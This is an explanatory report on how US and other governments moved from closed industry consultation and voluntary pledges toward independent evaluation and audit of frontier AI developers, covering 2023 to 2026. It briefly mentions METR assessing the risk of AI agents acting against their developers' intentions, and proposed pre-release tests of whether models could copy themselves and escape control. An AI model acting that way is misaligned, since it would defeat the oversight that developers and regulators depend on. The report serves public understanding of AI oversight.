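# From industry consultation to independent oversight of frontier AI developers

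## What counts as independent oversight

Independent oversight of frontier AI means that the companies building the most capable AI systems are scrutinized by bodies they do not control. Those bodies must have access to evidence and a way to publish their findings or get problems corrected. In 2023, governments had little such oversight and learned about new systems mainly from the developers, through private meetings and voluntary pledges. The United States, Britain, the European Union and several other governments have since moved toward outside testing, audit requirements and legal powers, though at very different speeds. As of December 2026, the main US arrangement is still voluntary.

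### The developers and what they hold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Several US laws and bills count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Officials can verify computing power more easily than performance, but performance is more closely related to risk, since a developer with better methods could reach a dangerous capability with less computing.

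As of December 2026, the main US developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. All five signed the White House's AI accord in September, as did the chipmaker Nvidia, although the White House's December list of signatories names SpaceX instead of xAI, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) puts the Chinese company DeepSeek in the same group, along with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft.

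Governments began by asking these companies because the companies hold the models, the computing power to run them, the staff who understand them and the results of internal tests. In early 2023, an official who wanted to know what an unreleased model could do had almost no one else to ask. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders see little of how a developer builds, tests and safeguards a system, and that most governments struggle to hire and keep people who could find out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance therefore turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it have a stake in the result.

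### Basic terms

In closed consultation, officials making policy take advice mainly from the companies concerned, in meetings without a public record. Examples include the private meetings and salon dinners that policy experts described to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

A voluntary commitment, such as the September 2026 accord, is a public promise that a company has no legal obligation to keep. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump's AI Accord* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Such promises can also weaken when a government changes. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the pledges they had made to the Biden administration from 2023 on, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary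 AI commitments go from here*).

The terms "evaluation" and "audit" overlap in everyday use, but the difference matters for the laws and bills of 2025 and 2026. An evaluator measures something about a model or the organisation that runs it, such as the model's capabilities, its behaviour or how well its safeguards hold. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for this assessment, which it describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An auditor checks whether a company's conduct matches a claim or a rule. METR has done this kind of work too. In May 2026 it published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on the dangers of automating AI research, and said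 it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the review anticipated (METR, 2026).

Under licensing, a company needs government permission before it may act. Medicines are the standard example. US drug makers have needed approval before sale since a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Public oversight means that a public authority has legal powers over the company, whether or not it also grants licences. *California SB 53* (2025) created a modest form of it. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must publish a safety framework (their written rules for finding and limiting severe risks) and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

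### Six questions for any arrangement

"Independent" covers a wide range of arrangements. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks auditors by who controls them. The lowest level is a company that reviews itself, followed by a second team under the same management, then a separate organisation that the company pays. The highest level is an auditor that someone other than the company appoints and pays, and that has access rights it can enforce.

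Independence depends on more than who controls the auditor, because an outside body can take part in a test without having much say over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and no document shows that Kenya ran a model. The paper therefore counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can judge and publish without undue influence, have the practical means to run and repeat the tests, and have enough institutional continuity to keep doing so.

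Six questions separate the stronger arrangements from the weaker ones.

1. Who sets the standard? A legislature, a regulator, a standards body or the developer may write the rules against which an assessor judges. If the developer writes them, an auditor can confirm that the company kept its own rules, however lax those are.

2. Who chooses the assessor? A company that picks its own can pass over a strict one. In October 2026 Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

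3. Who pays? An assessor that lives on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer content, and most outside audits of algorithms run on such fees, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander. One proposal, in Tech Policy Press, is for frontier companies to pay into a common fund, which would still be industry money but would loosen the tie between an assessor and any single client.

4. What may the assessor see? Access can stop at the public product or extend to a model's internal workings, training records and staff interviews. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, which is too little to tell whether a company has held back its worst results.

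5. Who reads the findings? A report may stay with the company's executives, or go on to its board, a regulator or the public. The right to publish matters most where no regulator receives the full version, because publication is then the only way the findings leave the building.

6. Who can compel a correction? An assessor may find a fault and have no means of getting it fixed. British and US government testers have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers dealt with them, but by choice; a drug regulator can withhold approval until the manufacturer acts.

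An arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. Under terms that Anthropic announced in October 2026, six METR staff use company hardware and office space and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. According to Reuters, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what METR publishes, and METR may dispute the redactions in public. This gives METR far more access and freedom to publish than was usual in 2025. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with a lower tier of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

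According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators post resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for appointment or enforcement. A regulator sends the examiner and can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas Anthropic selected METR, and the reported terms give METR a right to publish but no power to issue orders.

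### Regulatory capture

Who holds these positions matters because of the risk of regulatory capture, a long-standing concern in political science. Capture occurs when policy is bent toward the industry it is supposed to regulate. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry brought about by influencing policymakers. Under this definition, neither a bad law that no company influenced nor heavy lobbying that leads to a good law counts as capture.

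In the classic account, published by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out. Critics of AI licensing often have this account in mind. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared the opposite, that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed attempts to use AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run may cost billions of dollars.

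The study is based on 17 anonymous interviews that the lead author held online in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States with a few from Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked what was missing and which were most relevant to AI. Two authors independently coded the transcripts and found that six channels of influence came up most often.

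| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies frame which risks and remedies officials discuss, for instance by warning that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners, the work of trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Research money and computing power that steer what universities study |
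| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of models and training data, and publicise favourable uses |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' technical reputation or social standing |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored content, jointly hosted events, close ties with journalists |

Voluntary commitments may be a form of agenda-setting. Some interviewees thought that when companies publish their own safety policies or sign pledges at the White House, they set the starting point for later regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this need not do harm, since self-regulation can be useful. But a promise with no legal force may still shape a law, and the first of the six questions, who sets the standard, may be answered before a legislature takes up the subject.

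The 17 interviews are reasonable evidence about which channels of industry influence informed people had noticed in early 2024, but weak evidence about which ones changed policy. The sample was not random, the table may have prompted some of the answers, and company staff had no chance to give their side. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, though many were uneasy about the amount of industry influence, and the paper warns against reading its results as proof of capture.

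Birhane and colleagues reach a much harsher verdict two years later. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape the public story about AI, and evasion or contentious readings of existing law. They call the situation an emergency. Their count does not settle the disagreement because it covers reported tactics but not how far those tactics changed policy. The 2024 study's stricter definition of capture requires an effect on policy as well as a tactic.

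Public comments on proposed rules offer a partial test of the fear that companies swamp officials with technical material. US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite written comments from anyone and consider them before deciding. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information concerning AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the flow of information.

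That finding is about what reached the agencies, and a company can be persuasive without citing much. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Still, the comments are on file, so anyone can repeat the count, which isn't possible for what is said at a private dinner.

### The case for consulting industry

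Excluding the companies would still be unwise. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge and insight into what is happening inside the firms. Developers know which tests their models have passed or failed, what a safeguard costs and where it tends to fail. A regulator that drafted rules without consulting them would have to guess at much of this.

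Speed is another argument. According to the National Law Review, detailed technical rules can go out of date quickly. The people who see a change first are usually the ones making it. Wei and colleagues favour giving civil society more access, but they concede that wide consultation can slow policy down and that no one has yet found better methods for a fast-moving field.

Rules also have to be practical. A requirement to hand over every detail of a model's safeguards might help an attacker more than the public, and an impossible testing deadline produces paperwork rather than proper testing. Companies have their own reasons to prevent such mistakes. One interviewee in the 2024 study noted that badly designed regulation is bad for business, and another said that companies want rules that do not keep changing. Industry sometimes even asks for more regulation. Brundage and colleagues recall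 that aviation leaders championed the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed that aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

Aviation is also a cautionary example. Brundage and colleagues attribute the Boeing 737 MAX disasters to too much self-certification and too much deference to the manufacturer. Expertise, speed and practicality are good reasons to ask a company what it knows, but much weaker reasons to let it choose its own assessor or decide alone whether it has passed.

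Even consultation with industry needs some outside check. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials, experts in preventing cybercrime, to represent it. They gave the committee both useful knowledge and points that suited the company. A committee without technical staff or independent test results would have had trouble telling the two apart.

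## The closed meetings and voluntary pledges of 2023

The US government began by meeting the heads of the AI companies. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google at the White House. President Biden joined them briefly. According to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*, the meeting lasted two hours, and Biden told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" on what was most needed to protect society.

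The White House (2023) published a readout that lists everyone present and three topics of discussion. These were how open companies should be about their systems, how to evaluate and verify that a system is safe, and how to protect systems from attackers. The readout does not give any executive's views on them. It records only that officials and executives agreed that safeguards needed more work, and that the executives would keep talking to the administration.

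Biden also met AI experts and researchers in San Francisco in June, and Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July. But the summer's main written result was a set of promises by companies.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made the promises on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the startup Inflection. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, which the companies intended to keep until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others already released.

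The first commitment concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find out how it can go wrong. Outsiders could check some commitments far more easily than others.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Internal and external tests for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication, use of tools, and societal harms such as bias | Whether a company reports such tests, but not how thorough they were |
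| 2. Information sharing | A forum for shared standards and for news of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Whether a company belongs to a forum, but not what it shares there |
| 3. Security of model weights | Access only for staff who need it, a programme to detect insider threats, secure storage | Almost nothing without the company's help |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Bounties, contests or prizes for people who find and responsibly disclose weaknesses | Whether a scheme exists and what it covers |
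| 5. Marking AI content | Watermarks or provenance data for audio and images, and tools to recognise a company's own output | Whether the marks and tools exist and work |
| 6. Public reporting | A report on each significant new model, with its capabilities, limits, suitable uses and safety evaluations | Whether the report exists, but not what it omits |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Work on bias, privacy and child protection, and "empowering" trust and safety teams | Published research, but not how much power the teams have |
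| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support for work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and for public education about AI | Which projects exist, but not whether they are enough, since the text sets no amount |

Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has a bug bounty than whether it protects its model weights well. A company has to advertise a bounty if it wants strangers to report flaws, so the lack of a public scheme is evidence that it doesn't have one. A company with strong weight security may have good reason to keep the details private, which leaves outsiders unable to distinguish it from a company with weak security.

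The companies kept control of nearly every step of red-teaming. They promised to draw on independent experts, but they would design the testing regime themselves, and no outside body had a say in choosing the experts. They also promised to publish their safety evaluations, but could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible, and the text appointed no one else to make that judgment. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

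The administration described the pledges as only a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took a similar view in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). James Steyer, who founded the nonprofit Common Sense Media, was more sceptical and said that many technology companies had a history of not keeping such pledges.

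Some smaller competitors worried more about the regulation that might follow. Microsoft used the occasion to support licences for highly capable models, and O'Brien and Miller reported fears that the cost of complying with such rules would push out small firms, which is the kind of capture Stigler described.

On 12 September eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House (2023) called the pledges a bridge to government action and said that an executive order was on the way. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best model, while the July version covered models more powerful than the industry's best. Under the July wording, a company that never reached the frontier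 could have signed while committing to very little. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

### The AI Insight Forums

The day after the September signing, the Senate began its own private consultation. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, had announced a series of "AI Insight Forums" in June, with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich as co-hosts. The last two of the nine sessions took place on 6 December.

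The first forum had 22 guests. They included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Pichai, Altman, Nadella, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Arvind Krishna of IBM, according to Communications Daily's *Musk Backs AI Regulation; Warren, Hawley Criticize Closed AI Forum* (2023). Civil rights and labour groups were also represented. The only academic was Deborah Raji, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias. About 60 percent of the guests were well-known figures from large technology companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023).

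Schumer invited all 100 senators, and more than 65 came. Each guest spoke for three minutes, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion. The other senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests aloud, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

The hosts kept out the press and the public. *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit* reported Rounds's explanation that closed doors would prevent "grandstanding" for the cameras and make senators comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. This explanation has some merit, since a senator who fears looking ignorant on television may not ask a basic question, but it fits poorly with a meeting at which most senators could not speak.

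Senators from both parties objected to the forum. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend and called it "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age", according to Confino (2023) in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*. He wanted the executives to testify in public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but complained that senators had to sit and listen while the companies received special treatment. She did not oppose hearing from industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, but thought the format kept senators from holding the companies accountable.

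People outside Congress criticized the guest list as much as the closed doors. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry, estimated the combined wealth of the people in the room at $550 billion and found it hard to see how they could represent the wider public (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*). Other senators were more content. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, did not understand why the meeting was closed but found it helpful, and Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, said she had expected little and learned a lot.

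Schumer had made the case for the format in a June speech (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He said Congress had long experience of labour, health and defence law but almost none of AI. At a normal hearing, each member asks questions for five minutes, often on unrelated matters, and Schumer argued that AI would have changed before Congress learned enough that way to act. At the forums, legislators were to listen to experts who disagreed with one another. Hearings would continue, and committees had held eight on AI before the first forum.

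After the first session, Schumer compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided about $280 billion in funding to increase American semiconductor manufacturing. Committees would again write the bills, using technical information from the forums, according to Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023). The comparison works better for spending than for oversight, because a chipmaker and a government that wants more domestic chips can agree on subsidies fairly easily, while a company advising on who should inspect it has more reason to slant its advice.

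The best-known result of the first forum was that everyone raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. This committed nobody to much. Microsoft favoured licences, Krishna opposed them, and the guests also disagreed on whether Congress should create a new agency. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites an attendee who said there appeared to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment of AI systems. If so, this was the most important point of agreement. But the attendee spoke anonymously because of the forum's rules, so the public could not tell which executives had supported independent assessment and could not hold them to it later.

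Later forums were less lopsided. Five of the 15 guests at the session on work came from labour unions, and seven of the 16 at a session on high-impact uses such as finance and health came from industry. The last forum, on national security, again favoured industry. Of its 21 guests, Miller counted two from civil society groups and one from a union, while many of the others came from technology and defence companies. Schumer's office also published participants' statements, including those in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, so outsiders could read the prepared positions but not the discussion.

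At the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, Schumer asked 17 participants to give, in 30 seconds or less, their probability that AI would lead to disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. This suggests that guests' interests may have affected their advice, but Russell was not a neutral observer, having long warned about such risks, and people who think AI is safe may be more likely to invest in it in the first place. Without a transcript, nobody who wasn't there can check his account.

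### The Senate roadmap

In May 2024 the four hosts published their conclusions as a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its most concrete proposal from the forums was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year, a level that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed. Rumman Chowdhury, a guest at the first forum, told Roll Call (2023) that Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, brought up the figure there. After the second forum, Schumer said that almost all the experts there wanted sustained federal investment.

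The roadmap was much less definite about oversight. It encouraged committees to work on standards for testing and auditing, but it contained no bill and proposed neither a licence nor a new regulator. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already proposed both, with an oversight body that could audit certain AI systems before granting a licence. The independent assessments that guests at the first forum had reportedly liked did not become a requirement either. Few guests opposed federal money for research, but they had disagreed about the form of regulation from the first day, and the roadmap left that dispute to the committees.

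### Scoring the companies

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang and colleagues tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the pledges, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

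The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77, while Apple had the lowest, at 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September about 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the authors suspect that the early signatories scored higher because the pledges already fitted their business better.

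Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 percent. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but its company scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two to show that their red-teaming had covered all the risks on the list.

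These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero can mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise and published nothing. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish. The ambiguity matters most for weight security, where secrecy can be prudent. Still, at least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure was possible.

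The score for bug bounties was only 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. This is stronger evidence of a real failing, because a bug bounty only works if people know about it.

Other scores overstate the companies' performance. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks. Among the eight that did make them, the average was 84 percent. The scorers also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the child protection point for working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

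The study also cannot show what the pledges changed, since companies might have published the same reports and run the same tests without pledging to. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what a company must do to fulfil them and require each company to report, perhaps after six months, what it did and whether it would have done so anyway.

### The six questions applied to the pledges

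The White House and the companies set the standard for the pledges together, but worded it so loosely that Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before they could score the companies. Each company chose its own assessors. The pledges did not cover payment, so a company could hire and pay its red-teamers directly.

The company also decided what access testers got. Testers had no right to see a model's inner workings, its training records or a version without safeguards. The public would get a report on each significant new model, but neither the testers nor the government had a right to publish or receive the full findings.

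Nobody could force a company to fix a serious fault. If an outside expert found one the day before a launch, the company could fix it, delay the release or go ahead, and the pledges set no penalty for going ahead.

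## Testimony to Congress, 2023 to 2025

Sam Altman of OpenAI attended the White House meeting of 4 May 2023 and testified under oath before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. He had discussed AI safety with officials before, but this time the full transcript was public.

### How a hearing works

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the public record of its hearing on 16 May 2023. It contains the full transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements, letters from outside groups and the witnesses' later answers to senators' written questions.

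Witnesses before the Judiciary Committee usually swear an oath. A sworn witness who knowingly lies about something material commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison, and a separate law on false statements can apply even without an oath. These laws cover claims of fact, such as Altman's statement that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. An executive can support licensing one year and oppose it two years later without breaking these laws, because they don't cover opinions.

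Committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Defying one can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress, but only if the chamber votes to refer the case and a prosecutor decides to pursue it.

A written question is much weaker than a subpoena. After the May hearing, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked OpenAI for a list of its tests for dangerous capabilities and a list of the tests a model had to pass before release. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered the first request by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, a safety report OpenAI had already published. He answered the second by describing a process in which a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as the share of harmful requests a model should refuse, and sometimes relied on its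 staff's judgment that they understood the risks well enough. Kennedy learned how OpenAI made decisions but did not get a list of tests with pass marks. A subpoena could have demanded the internal results.

Congress can use hearings and subpoenas to get information, but only a law can require a company to test a model, delay a release or admit an auditor.

### Altman, Marcus and Montgomery, May 2023

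Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened the May hearing by playing a recorded statement that was written by ChatGPT and spoken by a software clone of his voice. His Republican counterpart, Josh Hawley, later boycotted the Senate's closed forums. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of current AI systems, testified alongside Altman.

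Altman gave his clearest proposal when Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. He wanted a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Models would have to pass set safety tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit compliance.

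Altman's proposal went much further than the White House pledges that OpenAI signed two months later. It would have given the government a say in the standards and the power to stop a company that broke them. He did not say who would choose or pay the auditors.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, pressed Sam Altman on which models an AI law should cover. Altman said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Several later US laws and bills used computing power thresholds.

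Altman's written proposals were looser than his spoken ones. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked for "licensing or registration requirements" together with incentives to comply. With registration alone, the government would learn only that a model exists. In his June answers, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing, but only for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe.

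Altman told the senators that OpenAI obtained "independent audits" before releasing any new system. His written testimony describes outside testing that was useful but was not an audit. It mentions feedback from outside experts and a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions on its own.

Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines before a company released a system to, say, 100 million people. He also proposed an agency that could recall products, and more money for safety research. Montgomery argued for regulating risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country needed a new agency, Montgomery said she didn't think so. Later Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a new agency alongside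 existing regulators, and she answered "absolutely".

Marcus also got Altman to name his worst fear. When Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, Altman talked about jobs. Marcus said this was probably not Altman's worst fear, and Blumenthal let Altman reply. Altman then said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world. No outside critic could have intervened in this way at the White House meeting on 4 May, because only officials and company heads attended.

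The senators disagreed about whether an agency would work. Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling their regulators, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more. He also feared regulatory capture, in the form of rules so burdensome that only large companies could follow them. Blumenthal thought the main danger was that a new agency would lack money and scientific staff, which would let companies "run circles around" it.

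After hearing Altman's three reforms, Kennedy asked him whether he would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The exchange was light-hearted, but a company that helps pick its regulator's staff gains a good deal of influence over the regulator. Blumenthal also mentioned that he had already talked privately with Altman and with IBM, so the hearing had not replaced private consultation.

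### Amodei, Bengio and Russell, July 2023

On 25 July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and two academics, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks, and he asked for a system of testing and auditing for new models. Russell told the senators that his research was about how people can keep power over machines that become more powerful than they are (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). In an essay based on his testimony, Bengio called for regulation and public investment in research to prevent catastrophic outcomes, including misuse and loss of control.

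A developer and two university scientists agreed that government should intervene. Their agreement is somewhat persuasive because the academics had no AI product to defend. But all three were already known for taking catastrophic risk seriously, and a panel that included a sceptic would have sounded less united.

### The insiders, 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments, and use confidentiality agreements that keep staff quiet. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

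One signatory, William Saunders, had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. On 17 September he testified at the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, with three others who, like him, did not speak for a developer: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, gave the most specific evidence. According to The Decoder, he said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Outsiders had been able to check almost nothing about the security of model weights. Altman had written in his 2023 testimony that OpenAI maintained strict internal controls and had safeguards against the theft of models. Both statements could be true if the controls existed but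 had weaknesses. An outside inspection could have settled the matter, but the senators had only the two men's testimony.

Saunders said he resigned because he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TechTarget reported that he asked for testing before and after release, a duty to share the results, and protection for whistleblowers.

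*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focused on the gap between how people inside the leading AI companies talk about AI and how the public sees it. According to TIME, she told senators that the biggest difference was that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat building AGI as "an entirely serious goal". She also described cases in which companies had ignored safety concerns to release products sooner.

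Toner was not a neutral witness. She was one of the directors who removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned days later. Saunders had resigned in protest. People who leave a company unhappy are more likely to testify against it than those who stay and think its safety work is good. Even so, no earlier hearing had produced evidence like theirs. In 2023 the senators had heard from executives about their own companies' safeguards and from academics who had never worked inside those companies.

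### Altman's reversal, May 2025

Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. Republicans now controlled both the Senate and the White House. The other witnesses were all industry executives too: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI.

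| Issue | Altman in 2023 | Altman in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | An agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw licences | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | Models should have to pass specific tests before release | Federal standards "can be helpful", but are not needed |
| Competition with China | An agency could slow American companies and help China | The country needs "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |
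| Regulation in general | Government intervention will be critical | Some guardrails are needed, and companies need legal clarity |

Accounts of the "disastrous" remark differ slightly. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that Altman was rejecting prior approval by the government. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, says more broadly that he was rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. A law could require a company to test a model without requiring it to get permission, so on the broader reading Altman's position had changed even more. The narrower reading is probably right, since the political forecaster and AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford also took him to mean government approval.

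Altman was more reluctant about standards than the executives beside him. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith all said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

Altman cited competition as his reason. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, reported his warning that ill-considered rules would slow America down in a race with China. He had listed this danger first among the risks of a new agency in 2023, but he gave it far more weight in 2025.

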